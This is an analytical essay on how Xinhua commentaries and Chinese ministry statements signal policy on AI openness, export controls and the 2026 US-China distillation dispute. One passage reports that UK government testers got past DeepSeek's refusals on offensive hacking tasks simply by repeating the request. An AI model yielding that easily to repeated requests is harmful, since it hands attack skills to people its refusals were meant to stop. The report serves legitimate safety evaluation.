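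Xi made risk one of his four main points. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, said that AI must always remain under human control, and near the end spoke of measures to "forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati, one of the specialists in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, said this was his first known mention of loss of control in AI specifically. She was not sure that he meant what AI safety researchers usually mean by it, which is systems that act in ways their developers cannot stop. Someone who read only Xinhua's commentary would not know that human control was an issue. Xinhua's ordinary news report, in the version that Botswana's Daily News carried, *Xi offers four observations on AI development governanance* (2026), kept the point.

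Chinese specialists had discussed these dangers in detail well before the commentary. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes a framework from China's most influential AI standards body that shows growing concern about loss of control and the misuse of open-source models.

The second concern arises from the openness that Xinhua's writers praise, because a developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them. Colville reports in ASPI's newsletter that the UK's AI Security Institute tested two Chinese open-weight models on offensive hacking skills and found them level with closed models released four or five months earlier. The testers got past DeepSeek's refusals by repeating the request a few times. Neither the commentary nor the two DeepSeek articles mentions this kind of risk. Shi and Ma do raise one worry, about jobs. They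 cite an aspiring illustrator who fears competing with AI, and another social media user who advises him to learn to use it.

### How open is China?

Good evidence supports Xinhua's claim about Chinese openness. Meinhardt and colleagues found that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, between August 2024 and August 2025, slightly ahead of American developers at 15.8 percent. In September 2025, 63 percent of new modified models on the site were built on Chinese ones. Global Times' *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (2026) cites a March 2026 Hugging Face report that put the Chinese share of downloads over the previous year at 41 percent. Downloads don't measure use very well, but the Chinese share of them is clearly rising.

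Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that American companies, too, increasingly choose Chinese open models because they are cheaper and nearly as good. It also reported signs that Washington might ban the most advanced of these models. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department had asked Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its strongest models, but it later lifted the restriction. Xinhua could have cited both cases.

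Beijing has its own reasons for this generosity. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China sees the popularity of Chinese models as a chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. This counts against Xinhua's picture of a country that measures leadership by "how much progress it helps others achieve", though it doesn't make the models less useful to the people who download them.

The commentary leaves out China's own restrictions, of which there were several by July 2026. In late April, the state planning commission blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, a company that makes AI agents (programs that carry out tasks instead of just answering questions). Manus had already moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore, but its early code came from Beijing and Wuhan. Marina Zhang (2026), of the University of Technology Sydney, writes that officials decided Manus's technology needed approval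 before any transfer abroad. Nation Thailand reports that new State Council rules gave the authorities a legal basis from 1 July to undo foreign deals, even completed ones.

Nine days before the commentary, *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) cited a Reuters report that the Commerce Ministry had met leading AI companies to discuss restricting overseas access to their best models, including open ones. Xinhua's commentary mentions neither these talks nor Manus. Its contrast between sharing and restricting holds only for models that Chinese companies have already released, because Beijing was also restricting companies, engineers and unreleased technology.

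In his speech, Xi encouraged "open source, openness, collaboration and sharing", which many listeners took as a promise that Chinese models would stay open. Colville points out that the Chinese phrase is an old policy slogan that covers many kinds of shared technology and is vague enough to let Beijing withhold its best models later.

On 16 October the Chinese government published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to its list of banned or restricted exports. *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) reports that models with at least 2 trillion parameters could need export permission, and K3 is above that size. But the draft exempts technology already public through open-source release, which should cover K3, and *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that foreigners could still use restricted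 models online. It is less clear whether Moonshot could freely publish the weights of a successor. Concordia AI, which publishes *AI Safety in China*, headlined its analysis "not the end of open weight".

Xinhua reported the draft in *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). It relayed the ministry's explanation that China needed to prevent the "improper proliferation" of technology and stop attackers from using AI to get past national security defences. The ministry also said the measures did not target any country. Xinhua gave space to Beijing's security reasons, which its commentaries on chips had not done for Washington's.

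## What the commentaries signal about official policy, and how Western readers interpret them

A Xinhua commentary could signal Chinese policy by repeating an existing government position, setting the tone of a dispute, or announcing something new. Threats of retaliation are the easiest announcements to check for, because a text either contains one or doesn't. The 2026 dispute over distillation is a good test because Chinese ministries, Party publications and Xinhua all wrote about American complaints within a few months.

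### The distillation dispute

The dispute began in February, when the American company Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used many fraudulent accounts to distil its models, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology chief, made a similar charge against Chinese entities in general. Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry rejected Kratsios's charge the next day, and Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026) relayed his response.

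Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. A senior White House official then accused the company of secretly copying one of Anthropic's models to develop K3, and other American officials talked of sanctions. China's Commerce Ministry replied on 27 July. It called the American position "a typical form of AI hegemony" and promised "all necessary measures" against any action that caused material harm to China's interests, according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026).

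Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. CSET's introduction points out that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries. Both claims could be true, but the denial is harder to believe if the practice is so common.

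State and Party media quickly took up the ministry's language. China News Service's *中国AI靠蒸馏“窃取美国知识产权”？* (2026), published the next day, opens with the phrase about AI hegemony and repeats the ministry's warning near the end. On 1 August, the Party journal Qiushi published Li's *携手反对人工智能霸权行径* (2026), which quotes the ministry and uses the phrase in its title, roughly "Join hands to oppose AI hegemony". Five days later, China Daily, an English-language state newspaper, ran the editorial *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026), accusing Washington in the headline of blaming China while distilling its models.

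The Xinhua commentary closest to the dispute is *China's AI models bring innovation, opportunities, not threats* (2026), dated 29 August. It contains no threat and never uses the word "distillation". Xinhua asks why "some Western politicians" still "fabricate negative accusations", but does not say what the accusations are. Most of the piece praises Chinese models for their downloads, low cost and usefulness to developing countries. It also cites a letter in which Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others opposed restrictions on open-weight models. The ministry had made a similar argument a month earlier, when it cited nearly 200 American start-ups that wanted to keep their access to Chinese models.

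No known Xinhua Commentary mentions distillation by name. One may exist, since Xinhua publishes a great deal and outlets that reprint its articles sometimes drop the "Commentary" label.

On 8 September three American security agencies issued a joint advisory about distillation. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, reports that the agencies named six Chinese companies and listed the American models each had allegedly targeted. They also disputed the training cost that made DeepSeek famous, presumably the figure Xin had repeated.

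The Commerce Ministry answered the next day, promising "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). People's Daily's Zhong Sheng column, *技术问题政治化，美国霸权老套路* (2026), followed in Chinese on 16 September. The English version, People's Daily's *Politicizing a technical issue exposes U.S. hegemonic logic* (2026), is dated 21 September, so anyone following only the English texts would have dated the column five days late.

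| | Commerce Ministry, 27 July | Xinhua Commentary, 29 August | Commerce Ministry, 9 September | Zhong Sheng, 16 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names distillation | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Accuses Washington of "double standards" | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Charge of hegemony | "AI hegemony" | None | "Technological hegemony" | "Tech hegemony" |
| Accuses the US of anxiety | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
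| Claims that US companies distil Chinese models | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Threat | "All necessary measures" | None | "Resolute countermeasures" | "Resolute countermeasures" |

Zhong Sheng took much of the column from the ministry. In Chinese, the sentence containing the threat is identical to the ministry's except for an added clause about damage to China's legitimate rights and interests. The column did add other material, including a quotation from an American researcher, Denis Simon, and an argument that Washington's restrictions had spread from chips to AI models. But the ministry had already announced the response, and People's Daily repeated it under a well-known foreign-affairs pen name.

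The ministry's statement of 9 September was therefore the first of these texts to threaten countermeasures explicitly. DW's *美国警告制裁中国AI公司 北京反控美企蒸馏模型并威胁反制*, a Chinese-language report by the German broadcaster, had already described the July statement in its headline as threatening *fanzhi* (countermeasures), a word the ministry had not used. The July phrase "all necessary measures" could include retaliation, but it could also mean a formal complaint. In September the ministry named the American action that would provoke it and the kind of response it would make. MLex's *China rebuffs US AI-distillation allegations, vows countermeasures* (2026) treated this as a warning of retaliation, which is a fair reading.

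Xinhua's commentary of 29 August contained no hint that the Commerce Ministry would be threatening retaliation eleven days later. Someone who used it to judge Beijing's mood would have expected a calm argument about open models. The American advisory is a better explanation for the change than anything in the commentary.

The table shows the ministry using the word "anxiety" after Xinhua did, but this is very weak evidence that it took the word from Xinhua. Xinhua accused Washington of "strategic anxiety" on 29 August, and the ministry, which had not used the idea in July, spoke of American anxiety on 9 September. However, China News Service and Li had both used the word by 1 August, and it is a very common insult in Chinese writing about the United States.

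### Comparing phrases across languages

Readers who compare English phrases can mistake differences in translation for different levels of anger. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs translated part of Guo Jiakun's answer of 24 April as "groundless", while Xinhua used "utterly groundless" and AFP used "entirely baseless".

Xinhua's summaries also leave things out. Its English report of the July statement omits the charge of "double standards", which appears in the full text that the newsletter Sinocism published in Chinese and English under the name of China's Ministry of Commerce (2026). Anyone comparing Xinhua's two English reports would conclude that the ministry first made this charge in September.

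The September report has a larger gap. In *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), also from Sinocism, China's Ministry of Commerce complains that some American AI companies abuse their position by putting broad geographic restrictions in their user agreements. It suspects that the advisory was meant to support those terms. Xinhua's English report left out this complaint, which was the ministry's most specific one about the companies. Xinhua also moved the threat to the end and dropped the ministry's closing hope that the two countries would work together, which made the statement sound a little harsher than it was.

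### Does a milder tone mean better relations?

Lu and colleagues attacked the United States by name in May 2025, but Xinhua's commentary for the Shanghai conference in July 2026 criticised restrictions without naming the country. The state of relations between the two governments might explain the difference.

Some evidence from 2026 supports this. Trump visited Beijing in May, and he and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. The following month People's Daily called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation between the two countries. It still objected to chip controls, but blamed "some people" in the United States (Tian, 2026, *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says*). On 14 July a commentary under another People's Daily pen name, Huan Yu Ping (2026), accused only "certain countries" of using AI governance to protect their competitive advantage.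 Xinhua's commentary three days later was similarly vague.

But relations had been improving in May 2025 too. Lu and colleagues published their attack eleven days after the two governments announced a tariff truce in Geneva, and Zeng's commentary on chip trackers appeared days after the truce was extended that August. Both pieces were hostile, which suggests that Xinhua does not always soften its commentaries when talks are going well.

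Other state media were also less polite in 2026. *U.S. 'Distillation' Hype on China's AI Is Absurd* (Liang and Hu, 2026) appeared in Science and Technology Daily on 16 May, two days after Trump and Xi met. *Who Is Real 'Supervillain' in Global AI?* (Liang and Hu, 2026), published on 18 July during the Shanghai conference, criticised by name Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, who had called China the "supervillain" of global AI. This is evidence against a general order to go easy on Washington that week, but diplomacy is still a possible explanation because propaganda officials may give Xinhua stricter instructions than a science newspaper.

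The occasion for each piece explains more. Lu and colleagues were responding to an American warning about Huawei's chips, and Zeng to American trackers, so both had to name the United States. Xinhua wrote the July 2026 commentary for a conference at which China was asking other governments to support its AI proposals, and a long attack on Washington would have distracted from them. The Commerce Ministry's September statement also fits this explanation. It responded to a reporter's question about the American advisory, so it was harsh even though Trump and Xi were due to discuss AI governance within weeks.

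Diplomacy may still affect smaller choices of wording. The August 2026 commentary criticised "some U.S. tech giants" but called the politicians only "Western". That could be deliberate tact towards the American government before the talks, or just a writer's habit.

### The reply to the November 2026 chip rule

Official statements also came first on 17 November, when Guo Jiakun responded to Washington's new rule on chip shipments and remote access. Xinhua reported that he called the American restrictions "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". "Long-arm jurisdiction" is China's usual name for American laws that reach foreign companies. Guo promised "necessary measures" but didn't mention countermeasures.

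The Commerce Ministry went further the same day. Its spokesperson said China would take countermeasures should the United States "insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry had been milder in June, when Washington tried to close what it called loopholes in its chip rules. Xinhua's report of that reply contains much of the same language about abused export controls and damaged supply chains, but no threat.

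So the added threat, not the repeated phrases, was the most informative part of the November statements. A reader who saw only Guo's answer would have missed the threat. The Commerce Ministry also runs China's export controls, which gives its warnings practical weight that a Foreign Ministry briefing lacks. No Xinhua Commentary on the rule has surfaced, so it is unclear whether Xinhua would have repeated the threat or left it out, as it did in August.

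### "China" or "Chinese state media"?

Reuters covered Zeng's commentary in August 2025, and the story ran under headlines that named different speakers. AllSides, an American news aggregator, carried it as *Chinese state media calls U.S. a 'surveillance empire'*, while the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah ran it as *China calls US 'surveillance empire' over chip shipment trackers*.

The text is more careful than the second headline. Reuters reporters Zhang and Woo attributed the words to "China's state-run media outlet Xinhua" and made clear that they came from a commentary. Daily Sabah's version kept both facts. Neither version mentioned Zeng, although the byline would have helped readers see that a named staff writer had chosen the phrase.

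The story also contained less news than its headline suggested. Zeng was commenting on Reuters' own report about the trackers, and Reuters then reported the commentary. The most useful information about Chinese policy was in the background paragraphs, where Reuters described what the government had done. China's internet regulator had questioned Nvidia, and the authorities had warned Chinese companies about using H20 chips.

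The word "China" is reasonable in AFP's *China calls US accusations of AI technology theft 'baseless'* (2026), because Guo Jiakun was answering for the Foreign Ministry. But "China calls" would look the same above a staff writer's commentary. Two headlines can't establish how often editors attribute such commentaries to "China", though they show how easily the original attribution can disappear between a news agency's text and a newspaper's front page.

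The label "state media" is also imprecise, because it covers Xinhua, People's Daily and a science newspaper without distinguishing them. The South China Morning Post was more precise about the People's Daily commentary of June 2026. Its headline called the newspaper the Communist Party's mouthpiece, and Tian described the commentary as one of Beijing's clearest accounts yet of how AI fits into relations with Washington. That description gives the commentary a lot of weight, which is more justified for People's Daily than it would be for Xinhua.

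### The "de-Americanized world" of 2013

A much more famous Xinhua commentary caused the same confusion years before the chip controls. On 13 October 2013, during a US government shutdown and a congressional dispute over the debt limit, the Xinhua writer Liu Chang called for a "de-Americanized world". Liu's proposals included a new international reserve currency to replace the dollar. Some foreign headlines attributed the call to China.

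The phrase was new and striking, but Zhou Xiaochuan, then governor of China's central bank, had already made the currency proposal in March 2009, when he called for a reserve currency independent of any single country. His essay was far better evidence of official thinking than Liu's commentary, because he ran the institution responsible for the subject. The Chinese government's reported holdings of US government bonds reached a record high the month after the commentary, which suggests it had not just decided to abandon the dollar.

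The commentary still showed that Xinhua's editors were willing to publish the argument to foreigners in English, and it probably reflected real frustration in Beijing, which had a great deal of money at risk if Washington defaulted. But a reader looking for a change of policy would have learned more from the central bank's purchases than from Liu's wording.

### What specialists read

Specialists on Chinese politics seem to spend little time on Xinhua's English commentaries. Sinocism translated the Huan Yu Ping column and both Commerce Ministry statements on distillation, and CSET translated the July statement. China Media Project has explained how official pen names work. None of them appears to have published a study of Xinhua's English commentaries on chips or AI. The Jamestown Foundation's work on China's AI proposals is about the proposals themselves, not Xinhua's commentaries.

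Pen-name columns are worth studying because each comes from a known institution and appears in a regular place. The People's Daily website lists Zhong Sheng and Huan Yu Ping alongside the newspaper's editorials and commentator articles, each with its own archive, so a researcher can check whether a column's language on a subject has changed. This is much harder with Xinhua's English commentaries because their bylines vary.

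Specialists looking for signals from the leadership have good reason to ignore Xinhua's commentaries, but anyone studying what China wants foreigners to believe does not. Xinhua's agreements with foreign media may carry the commentaries to many readers who have never heard of Zhong Sheng.

Quantitative researchers also prefer People's Daily. The best-known example is the Policy Change Index, which Julian TszKin Chan and Weifeng Zhong introduced in *Reading China* (2018). They trained an algorithm on past issues of the newspaper to predict which articles would appear on the front page, then tested it on later issues. When the algorithm makes more mistakes, the editors have probably changed their priorities, and Chan and Zhong argue that these shifts tend to come before changes in policy. Their index goes back to 1951, so they could compare it with events such as the economic reforms that began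 in 1978.

The index is of little use for studying Xinhua's English service. It relies on decades of articles from a newspaper written for Party members and officials, and on the printed front page, where editors have room for only a few articles. A Xinhua commentary's headline label and publication time don't show how important the editors thought it was. The index also detects broad changes in how much attention subjects get, so it would not help much in judging whether one phrase about chips is a threat.

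No comparable count of Xinhua's commentaries on the chip dispute has been found. A useful one would record each commentary's date, whether it named the United States, whether it made a threat, and what the American government and Chinese ministries had done in the preceding days. If commentaries regularly made threats before ministries did, they would deserve much more attention as signals of policy. In the distillation dispute, the Commerce Ministry made the threats.
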